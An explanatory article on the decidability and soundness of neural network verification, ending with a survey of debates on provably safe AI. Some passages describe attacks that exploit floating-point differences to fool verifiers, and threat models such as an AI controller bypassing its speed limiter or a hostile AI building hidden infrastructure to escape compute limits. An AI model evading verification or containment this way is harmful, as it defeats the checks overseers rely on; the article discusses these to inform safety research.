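Limiting the number of nodes makes verification of a graph classifier decidable, because there are then finitely many graph shapes to check. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* proves that quantising the numbers also makes verification decidable, even with a final sum over all nodes.

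Practical tools may restrict the input further. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) verifies networks that predict how electricity flows through a grid. It fixes the layout of the grid and lets only the measurements vary, such as voltages and the electrical properties of the lines. The test grids have up to 118 nodes. With a fixed layout, adding up the neighbours' labels is a linear operation, so only the ReLUs require approximation. Each proof covers one layout, so a grid with an extra line would need a new proof.

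### Transformers

A transformer represents each token of a text as a list of numbers and updates these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, *attention* gives every position a weighted average of information from the other positions, and a small ReLU network processes the result. In the original design, an encoder processes the input text and a decoder produces the output one token at a time, using the tokens it has already produced.

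*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) proves that such a transformer can carry out any computation, even with one encoder layer and three decoder layers. Questions about its behaviour over unlimited time are undecidable for the same reason as the halting problem. Later work concentrates on encoders alone, which apply a fixed number of layers and always stop. The basic question about an encoder is whether there is any text it accepts.

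This question is undecidable too. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves this for encoders with just two softmax attention layers and no information about the order of the tokens. The proof uses attention to multiply. Suppose a text consists of x copies of a, y copies of b and one end marker, so it has m = x + y + 1 positions. With x = 2 and y = 3, m is 6.

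1. Every position starts with the number 1 if its letter is a, and 0 otherwise. The first attention layer averages these numbers with equal weights, which gives x/m = 2/6.
2. ReLUs keep this value at each b and replace it with 0 everywhere else.
3. The second attention layer averages again. There are y copies of x/m among m positions, so the result is x·y/m² = 6/36.

The end marker occurs exactly once, so the same steps produce 1/m² = 1/36. The encoder can therefore compute (x·y − 6)/m² and accept only if this is 0. It accepts some text exactly when x·y = 6 has a solution.

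The same method works for any system of quadratic equations between letter counts, and every polynomial equation can be rewritten as such a system. The letter counts serve as the integers, and attention multiplies them. No algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof of this in 1970, answering Hilbert's tenth problem in the negative.

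Although softmax contains exponentials, the proof does not depend on Tarski's open problem, because all the attention weights are equal and the exponentials cancel out. According to *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), it is still unknown whether a single softmax layer is enough for undecidability.

An earlier proof, in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024), uses *hard attention*, which averages only over the positions with the highest score. The input text describes a triangle of coloured tiles, with one tile in the first row, two in the second, and so on. The encoder works out each tile's row and column, then uses attention to compare the tile with the next one in its row and the one below it. It accepts if all the colours fit together. It is undecidable whether a set of tiles can fill such a triangle with a given first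 tile and a given last tile.

The same paper shows that the problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits of precision grows only logarithmically with the text's length.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange also give two restrictions that make the question decidable. One is a maximum text length, which lets a program try every text up to that length. The complexity then depends on how we measure the problem's size. For their encoders, the problem is NP-complete if a limit of 1,000 tokens adds 1,000 to the size, and *NEXPTIME-complete* if it adds only 4, the number of digits in the limit. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the certificates can be exponentially long and checking them can take exponential time.

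Certifying that a transformer never gives a particular output is coNP-complete under the first way of measuring. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* proves this for transformers with two attention layers and finite arithmetic.

The other restriction fixes the number of bits per number but allows text of any length. A number with b bits can have only 2^b values, so the encoder cannot tell all long texts apart. If it accepts a very long text, we can cut out passages without changing the result until the text is at most exponentially long in the size of the encoder, so a program only has to check texts up to that length. The problem is in NEXPTIME if the numbers that represent positions repeat periodically. With arbitrary representations of position, it is still decidable but NEXPTIME-hard.

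Deciding whether two encoders always give the same answer can be even harder. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete when attention selects a single position, so solving it can require exponential memory.

Verification is decidable for a deployed language model with a maximum text length and a fixed number format, at least for one pass through its layers, but there are far too many possible texts to check them all.

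### Networks that control a system

A network that steers a vehicle or regulates a machine runs over and over again. At each step it receives the state of the system and returns a command, which changes the state. If the network and the model of the system are both piecewise linear, we can combine them into one ReLU network N, so that

next state = N(current state)

The safety property is that no run from a given starting region ever enters a forbidden region. *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves that whether this property holds is undecidable, even if the state consists of four numbers between 0 and 1, no layer has more than four units, and both regions are boxes.

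The proof turns a Turing machine into such a network. The network stores the tape as base-4 numbers with the digits 1 and 3, like the words in Post's problem. One number contains the tape to the left of the machine's head, and another contains the machine's internal state and the rest of the tape. Moving the head takes the first digit off one number and puts it in front of the other. A third number stores intermediate results.

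The fourth number is needed because a box contains many numbers that do not represent a tape, such as 0.6, which is 0.2121… in base 4. Without it, a run from such a point might enter the forbidden region even though the machine never halts. ReLU networks are continuous, so they cannot map every point in a box to a valid tape unless they map them all to the same tape. Instead, the network raises the fourth number above 0 when it reads an invalid digit and never lowers it again. The forbidden region contains only states where the machine has halted and the fourth number is 0.

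The problem is decidable if the number of steps is limited. It is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary and NEXPTIME-complete if it is written in binary. Without a limit, the problem is undecidable even for a single starting point, because no algorithm can determine in general whether a run that has not yet reached the forbidden region ever will.

Calculating the worst output over unlimited time is undecidable, even if the answer may be wrong by any fixed amount below 1/4. In contrast, allowing a small error does make verification decidable for sigmoid networks on a bounded set of inputs.

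The construction relies on magnifying small differences, because each shift of the tape multiplies a number by 4. After 20 shifts, a difference has grown by a factor of about 10^12. A network that never moves two states further apart cannot do this. *Iterated Narrow Networks* suggests that verification is easier for such networks but leaves this as an open problem.

Many controllers are nevertheless easy to verify for all time. Suppose the state is a single number x that starts between 0 and 1, and each step changes it to ReLU(0.5x + 0.25). After one step, x is between 0.25 and 0.75, which is within the starting range, so x stays between 0 and 1 forever. Proving this takes one ordinary query about a single step.

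### Finding counterexamples and confirming safety

If a recurrent network has a counterexample, a program can find it by running the network on every sequence of length 1, then every sequence of length 2, and so on. The tile puzzle above has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 sequences of up to four tiles, including the solution 1, 3, 1, 2.

A program cannot try real-valued inputs one by one, so the method needs a small change. For a controller, the program can use an ordinary ReLU verifier to check whether any starting state leads to the forbidden region in one step, then in two steps, and so on. For a graph network, it can go through the possible graph shapes and verify the network on each one for all labels.

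Satisfiability of the verification query is therefore semi-decidable for these networks, provided a program can recognise a counterexample when it reaches one. The program may be unable to do so with softmax or sigmoid if the output has to equal a threshold exactly.

If unsatisfiability were also semi-decidable, running both searches in parallel would decide every query, as it would in first-order logic. But the problem is undecidable, so every sound verifier must run forever or answer "unknown" on some safe networks in these classes.

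The verifier must even fail to confirm infinitely many safe networks. If it missed only finitely many, we could add a list of them to the program, and it would then confirm every safe network, which is impossible. The same limit applies to systems of axioms. If a program can check proofs from the axioms, and the axioms never prove a false safety property, then some safe networks cannot be proved safe from them. Otherwise, a program could confirm every safe network by listing all proofs.

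There is also no general way to calculate how long a search must run before we can conclude that no counterexample exists, because such a limit would make verification decidable. Fixed precision provides such a limit for transformers. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) similarly proves that, for transformers with two or more layers, no algorithm can calculate how long the training texts must be for correct behaviour to carry over to all longer texts.

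In first-order logic, a program can confirm the opposite answer:

| Query | Can a program always confirm "satisfiable"? | Can a program always confirm "unsatisfiable"? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network with an input of fixed size | yes | yes |
| Negation of a first-order formula | no | yes |
| ReLU network that runs for unlimited time | yes | no |

A program can confirm an answer if there is always finite evidence for it. In first-order logic, proofs are always finite, but counterexamples may be infinite. When a network runs for unlimited time, every counterexample to its safety is a finite run, but a safe network may have no finite proof of its safety.

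We can translate the same computer program into a first-order formula, as Turing did, or into a network that enters its forbidden region exactly when the program halts. If the program halts, the formula is valid, and a search will find a proof. The network is then unsafe, and a search will find a run that violates the safety property. If the program never halts, the formula is not valid and the network is safe, but both searches run forever.

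## How far can an answer of "unsatisfiable" be trusted?

An answer of "unsatisfiable" is only as reliable as the program that gives it, and these programs have made mistakes. Some solvers now write out a proof that a much simpler program can check, which removes most of this risk. But even a checked proof usually concerns a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds its results. The proof also establishes only the property as written, which may differ from the one its writer had in mind.

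### Why "satisfiable" is easier to check

An engineer can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Bunel and colleagues did this in 2017 when they compared verifiers on 500 properties of a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The simplest verifier passed the whole query to the solver Gurobi. Running the network showed that several of the counterexamples Gurobi returned did not violate the property. Gurobi had stopped at borderline solutions, and numerical errors made some of them invalid.

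A similar error that leads to a wrong answer of "unsatisfiable" is much harder to notice. A solver may have to refute thousands of cases to reach that answer. If it wrongly discards even one, it can miss a counterexample and still give the same answer as a correct refutation would.

### Wrong answers in the competitions

The yearly competition detects a wrong "unsatisfiable" when another tool submits a valid counterexample. The table shows how many main-track answers the judges counted as incorrect, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and Ladner and colleagues. A dash means the tool did not take part.

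| Tool | 2025, exact check | 2025, small tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |

These counts also include answers of "satisfiable" without a valid counterexample. Such answers may explain many of the errors by Agate, an unfinished tool, since the judges accepted none of its counterexamples.

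The two columns for 2025 score the same answers under two rules. The organisers first accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly, and then also if it came within one millionth of violating it. The second rule changed 433 answers of "unsatisfiable" from correct to incorrect. Not all of these are bugs, because a solver can correctly prove a property that holds by less than a millionth.

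This way of finding errors fails if no tool finds a counterexample. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no other tool refuted any of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. In 2026, ACT reported proving 200 properties in the same benchmark, and again no tool refuted any of them. ACT's answers may all be right, but the competition cannot confirm them. The benchmark's designers had removed images for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

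A better test uses properties whose answers are known in advance. One benchmark in the competition encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3SAT formulas as ReLU networks, much as the proof that verification is NP-hard does. In 2026, four tools solved all 100 problems, and the judges counted 14 of SuperSimple's answers as incorrect.

Zhou and colleagues instead hide counterexamples in trained networks. For each selected input, they choose a random point nearby and train the network to misclassify it by a small margin while resisting attacks everywhere else. The resistance is needed because many verifiers begin with an attack, and if it succeeds, they never run the part of the program that produces proofs. After discarding the points that a stronger attack could find, they had 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. These revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

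The developers of α,β-CROWN proposed a 60-property version of this test for the 2026 competition. Their own tool found 45 counterexamples and gave one incorrect answer. NeuralSAT found 13 and gave eight incorrect answers.

### Proofs that another program can check

One could try to prove the solver correct, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls this close to infeasible for a mature verifier, which is a complex library for several platforms. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents ProveSound, which checks the soundness of certifiers described in the specification language ConstraintFlow. Even if the description is correct, programmers can still make mistakes when they turn it into fast code.

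The alternative is to check each answer. The solver records its search as a *proof tree*, in a format that Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification*, describe. For the maximum network and the property y ≤ 1, the tree could look like this:

```
query: inputs between 0 and 1, y > 1
  lemma: z2 = x2 is at least 0, so r2 = z2
  lemma: z3 = −x2 is at most 0, so r3 = 0
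  split on the first ReLU
    active:    the equations add up to x1 − y = 0
    inactive:  the equations add up to x2 − y = 0
```

Each branch ends in a list of weights for the equations, which Farkas' lemma guarantees to exist. The checker then has three tasks:

1. At each split, it checks that the tree covers both phases of the ReLU.
2. It checks each lemma against a fixed set of rules. For example, if r = ReLU(z) and r is at most 5, then z is at most 5.
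3. At the end of each branch, it checks that the weighted sum of the equations contradicts the bounds, as both sums do here.

The checker does not search, so it can be far simpler than the solver. If a bug makes the solver wrongly discard a case, the weights for that case will not produce a contradiction, and the checker will reject the proof.

Cordeiro and colleagues report that Marabou can produce such proofs for several piecewise-linear activation functions and has its own proof checker. The checker was written in C++, which raised the question of whether it could itself be trusted, for example because its floating-point calculations might be imprecise. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, this concern led to the first proof checker for neural network verification that was itself formally proved correct.

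The proofs can be very large. When Reluplex proved the strong-right property of ACAS Xu in 2017, it made 58,914 splits, so a proof tree for that search would have 58,915 branches. If each branch stored one weight for each of the network's 305 weighted sums, the proof would contain about 18 million numbers, not counting lemmas.

Two projects try to make proofs smaller. Solvers often store lemmas during the search in case they need them later, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes those that the finished proof does not use. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), a work in progress, splits the proof in two. One part proves the property for a simplified network, and the other proves that this network over-approximates the original.

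Producing proofs can also slow down the solver, because it must work without techniques that it cannot yet justify in a proof, such as the optimisations that Isac and colleagues switched off in Marabou. The competition does not yet require proofs, though Ladner and colleagues name requiring them as a longer-term goal.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Even a correct proof may not apply to the deployed network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier *theoretically sound* if its proofs are correct for the network as a function on the real numbers, and *practically sound* if they are also correct for the numbers that the deployed network computes.

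A small network shows the difference:

y = ReLU(x + 2^24) − 2^24

On the real numbers, y = x whenever x is between 0 and 1, so the property "if x is between 0.6 and 1, then y ≥ 0.5" is true, and a solver can easily prove it. But many networks run in single precision, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits. From 2^24 (16,777,216) upwards, this format can store only even numbers. The computer rounds x + 2^24 to 2^24 for every x in that range, so y is 0 and the property fails. In double precision, a 64-bit format, the property holds.

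Few networks contain such large numbers, but much smaller errors matter when a property holds only narrowly.

The result also depends on the order of operations. In single precision, (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 is 0, but (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 is 1. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so two runs on the same input can give different outputs.

Many verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. This guarantees correct bounds on the exact result, but not on the result that another machine computes. If the verifier adds the three numbers in the second order, both its bounds are 1, but a deployed network that adds them in the first order outputs 0. Checking every order is impractical, since there are 34,459,425 ways to add just ten numbers.

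Szász and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit this. They built networks that behave normally in exact arithmetic but differently under a particular precision or order of operations. None of the verifiers they tested correctly bounded the outputs of the deployed networks. They also describe two related attacks from 2021. Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors inside a verifier's solver. Jia and Rinard's attack requires the verifier and the deployed network to use different precision.

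Such differences also arise by accident. The organisers of the 2025 competition found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. A proof and a counterexample can then both be correct, because they concern different functions. For the small network above, one tool could prove the property while another submitted x = 0.8 as a counterexample. Under the 2026 rules, the judges would run the network in single precision and count the proof as wrong.

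One remedy is to prove the property with a margin larger than any possible rounding error. A standard result in numerical analysis is that when a computer adds n numbers in any order, the error is at most about

(n − 1) · u · (|a1| + … + |an|)

where u is 2^−24 in single precision. For the small network, this is about 4, but the property holds with a margin of only 0.1, so the verifier would correctly refuse to certify it. In a deep network, the errors from each layer pass through all later layers, which can make the required margin large.

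*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding for certificates that rely on Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast a network's output can change as its input changes.

Another remedy is to deploy a network that uses fixed-point numbers, which are essentially integers. Adding integers gives the same result in any order unless a number becomes too large to store. Bit-level encodings can describe fixed-point calculations exactly. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point networks as a route to practical soundness.

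### Whether the property is the intended one

No solver or checker can determine whether a formula expresses what people want. Some mistakes are easy to find, such as an impossible input condition that makes the property vacuously true. It is harder to notice when a sensible-looking property covers much less than its name suggests.

For the CIFAR-100 benchmark of image classifiers, for example, the designers picked 100 random test images for each of two networks and asked whether the network is locally robust at each image. Each of α,β-CROWN's 127 proofs on this benchmark covers a small region around one photograph. A photograph shifted by a single pixel looks the same to a person but will usually fall outside its region, because the pixels along every edge change a lot.

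Researchers often summarise such proofs as *certified accuracy*, the share of test images for which a network is both correct and provably robust. One network in the 2026 competition classified 83.5 percent of its 10,000 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved it robust to changes of up to 2/255 per pixel for 66.0 percent. These proofs do not cover new photographs. Expecting a similar percentage on new photographs requires a statistical argument, which assumes that they resemble the test images.

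That assumption can fail. A traffic-sign classifier in the competition was correct on 96 percent of German test images but only 88 percent of Belgian and 82 percent of Chinese ones, even though the researchers kept only types of sign that also appear in the German data. The classifier's benchmark checks robustness around a few German images, so proving those properties would not have revealed the lower accuracy on Belgian and Chinese signs.

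Some benchmarks are meant to describe more realistic changes. MetaRoom covers small camera movements, for example of up to a hundredth of a millimetre. It allows each pixel to take any value between the lowest and highest recorded during the movement, in any combination. Most of these combinations are images that the camera could never take, so a counterexample may be irrelevant. Another benchmark uses a second neural network to generate slanted handwritten digits. Its proofs cover only the images that this network can generate, and real handwriting may slant in other ways.

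The same difficulty arises with text. One classifier in the competition is meant to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is a machine, however they phrase the question. To state this requirement formally, researchers generated rewordings of each question, converted them into lists of 30 numbers and took the smallest box that contains them all. A proof shows that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box, but a user's wording may lie outside it.

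## Do undecidability theorems rule out proofs of safety for AI systems?

Undecidability theorems don't prevent engineers from proving that a particular AI system has a safety property, or from designing the system so that the proof is easy. They rule out an algorithm that correctly decides, for every possible program, whether it is safe. In practice, the resources that proofs require and the difficulty of defining "safe" are bigger obstacles.

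### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the undecidability of halting to almost any question about what programs compute. If some programs have a property such as "never outputs a number above 100" and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

To see why, take any program T and input I, and write a new program that runs T on I and then outputs 101. If T halts on I, the new program violates the property. If T runs forever, the new program never outputs anything, so it has the property. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore decide halting. For other properties, the new program ends with whatever behaviour breaks the property. (If a program that never outputs anything already lacks the property, it ends with behaviour that has it.)

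The theorem covers what a program computes, not how it is written. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a checker can easily decide, for example, whether a program has at most 100 states, but that safety is about behaviour, so the theorem applies to it. But the way a program is written can guarantee its behaviour. If the last step replaces every number above 100 with 100, the program never outputs more than 100, and a checker only has to confirm that the step is there. This check rejects some safe programs but never accepts an unsafe one.

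### The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, apply this reasoning to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They assume the best case, in which people have already managed to write down a perfectly reliable set of control strategies. Their argument has four steps:

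1. To contain a program R that receives the state of the world D as input, a controller must stop R if running it on D would harm people, and allow it otherwise.
2. The controller therefore has to decide whether R would harm people on D.
3. No algorithm can decide this for every program and input. A program that runs T on I and then carries out a harmful action does harm exactly when T halts on I.
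4. A superintelligence can simulate any program on any input, so nobody can decide whether it will do harm.

The undecidability proof in step 3 is correct, but it uses a strict definition of containment, under which a controller must stop every harmful program and no harmless ones. A controller that also stopped some harmless programs would fail this definition but still keep people safe. Such a controller is possible, because it could run a program only if someone supplied a proof that the program is harmless, and checking a proof is decidable.

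A system may be provably safe even if it can simulate any program. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues assumes that running T is harmless, because T has no access to the outside world. A machine that only simulated T would therefore never harm anyone, whatever T was. In the proof, the machine's safety is undecidable only because its harmful action depends on whether the simulation ends.

Alfonseca and colleagues also consider formal verification but reject it. It works for restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains, but they think a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change could not do its job under such restrictions. Their objection depends on how much freedom a useful machine needs, which computability theory cannot settle.

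### A proof about one program

Rice's theorem does not imply that any particular program is hard to verify. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of containment with *busy beavers*, the Turing machines that write the most symbols before halting among those with the same number of states. No algorithm can identify them in general, and when the paper appeared, about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. But people could still settle these cases one by one. In 2024 an online collaboration, bbchallenge, used the proof assistant Coq to prove that the five-state record set in 1989 is the maximum.

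Some safe programs cannot be proved safe. Consider a program that lists all the consequences of the standard axioms of mathematics and outputs 101 if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program never outputs anything, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that this cannot be proved from those axioms. Gumbau Mezquita concludes from Gödel's work that a verifier based on fixed axioms will miss some safe AI systems. That is correct, but engineers who cannot find a proof for one design can choose another.

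Steve Omohundro, who advocates provably safe systems, argues that nobody needs to be able to verify all software, because engineers can design systems that can be verified. He made the argument in a comment on Andrew Dickson's sceptical essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*.

The theorems matter more to people who must judge programs they did not design. A regulator cannot have a tool that correctly decides, for every program companies might submit, whether it is safe. But the regulator can require a safety proof with each program and refuse any program without one.

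### Systems that always halt

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of Turing's halting proof to argue that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that its outputs are always acceptable. But the paper concludes that developers should build AI from components and operations already proved to preserve alignment. The online essay *The Verification Gap* cites the paper as evidence of provable limits on guaranteeing AI safety, but leaves out this more hopeful conclusion.

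Melo and colleagues describe a simple design of this kind. A *judge function* takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. If the judge rejects the AI's output, the system returns a default output that the judge accepts. The system therefore always satisfies the judge, and no one has to analyse the AI inside it. The default may be useless, though, and they acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge function.

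The design also requires an AI that always halts, because otherwise the judge may never receive an output. A language model halts if its developers limit the number of tokens it generates, but an agent that calls the model in a loop may run forever. A judge that examines each answer separately can also miss harm that several answers cause together. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They suggest allowing only about 2^5 final states, so specialists could examine each one.

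They also suggest that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other properties decidable, but this also requires a limit on the inputs. For example, suppose a program receives a number n, runs T for n steps, and outputs 101 if T has halted by then and 0 otherwise. The program halts on every input, but it is safe only if T never halts. If the inputs have a fixed length, there are finitely many of them, so the question is decidable.

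### Systems that rewrite themselves

In reply to Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, but argues that an AI able to rewrite itself needs a guarantee for every finite system it might become. He then applies Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a first-order formula is true in every finite structure.

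Gumbau Mezquita also considers a fixed rule that turns each version of a program into the next. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this relationship between versions instead of to safety itself. He concludes that developers can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

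This conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. The theorem is again about all programs, and it assumes a rule that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. For example, a vehicle's controller might rewrite its planning code every night but send each command through a speed limiter it cannot alter. One proof about the limiter then covers every future version of the controller, even though the controller's behaviour keeps changing.

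Gumbau Mezquita thinks such restrictions sacrifice generality, because he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as capable of unrestricted self-modification. By that definition the controller is not an AGI, but it could still do its job. The harder practical question is whether the controller can alter or bypass the limiter, which depends on the surrounding software and hardware.

Another impossibility result also depends heavily on its definitions. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and an AGI as one that always matches or exceeds human capability. They prove that no system can be safe, trusted (assumed to be safe) and an AGI at once. A system that declined to answer a question people can answer would not be an AGI by this definition, but it could still be safe.

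### Proofs about ordinary software

Whether a program ever crashes is also undecidable, since a crash can replace the output 101 in the proof of Rice's theorem. Yet people have proved for decades that particular programs do not crash, and AI has recently made this much easier.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Anthropic notes that such proofs used to require years of expert effort, which made them impractical for most projects. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software on large numbers of generated inputs, and the proofs run to 180 million lines.

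According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover 239 test programs that call the libraries. Each program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so testing could not have established this. The proofs assume mathematical models of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, which has a relatively simple instruction set.

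A week later, the security firm Zellic announced a proof about a complete Linux program for the more complicated x86 processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) explains that proving properties of the compiled program removes the need to trust the compiler.

Nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning either. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that proofs are an ideal task for language models, because a small checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again. In the same way, a network verifier produces a proof and a separate checker validates it.

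A proof that a library does not crash does not show that it does its job, since an image library that always returned the wrong picture would also pass. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, therefore argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and models. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Keles is optimistic about the technology but warns that verified systems can still have bugs.

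The success with software is therefore good evidence that undecidability is not a practical barrier, but weaker evidence that we can prove an advanced AI safe. A crash is easy to define. Programmers also usually have reasons for writing code as they do, and a proof can use those reasons, but the weights of a neural network come with none. Leading verifiers still run out of time on some image classifiers, and large language models can have a thousand times as many parameters as the largest network in the 2026 competition.

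### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a general framework for such proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts: a *world model*, which describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects; and a *verifier*, which proves that, according to the world model, the outputs meet the specification. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to demonstrate that their system is safe.

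The critics focus on the world model. Dickson argues that the proofs would apply only to a simplified version of the world. His example is NASA's Perseverance lander, whose software came with guarantees, although nobody had proved that it would land safely on Mars. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem, because developers must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

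Nora Ammann answers these objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model does not have to be exact, as long as it allows everything that can really happen. For example, it might specify only that a temperature stays below 50. If everything the model allows is safe, so is the real system, which is the same idea as over-approximating a ReLU.

Ammann also describes safeguards in case the model is wrong. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with measurements and switch to a simpler backup controller when they disagree. The proof for the main controller then only has to show that the backup could still recover control over the next few steps. Guarantees can also be probabilistic, such as a chance of at most 1 percent that a temperature exceeds a limit, or they can expire after a fixed time. She points out that every approach to AI safety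 makes assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit.

Her answer is convincing for systems such as aircraft, where engineers know useful limits on what can happen. But safety is harder to prove when a model allows more possibilities. Nobody has shown how to model people's reactions to an AI's advice with a range of possibilities broad enough to be reliable but narrow enough to prove anything useful.

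A commenter on Dickson's essay makes a strong case that some safety properties are very hard to specify. We can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But to prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database through a series of normal requests, we would need a specification that describes all the software the program might ever contact. The commenter expects biology to be much harder still.

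Omohundro is more optimistic about modelling the world, because physicists know the fundamental laws behind everyday events. Another commenter replies that nobody could predict from those laws alone how water freezes under pressure, and that engineers rely on experiments and large safety margins.

Events have supported Omohundro on how much effort proofs take. He cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and the software proofs suggest that these experts were not too optimistic. But proofs that software libraries do not crash do not refute Dickson's main claim that we should be extremely sceptical of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

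The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. A commenter asked Omohundro whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely. He replied that his focus is on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks. He wants proofs that software has no security holes and that hardware does not leak secrets. Provably secure hardware could then limit how much computing power an AI can use. The commenter objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem and suggested networks of sensors whose owners could prove that the sensors report only specified dangers, but he said that he did not yet understand the dynamics well.
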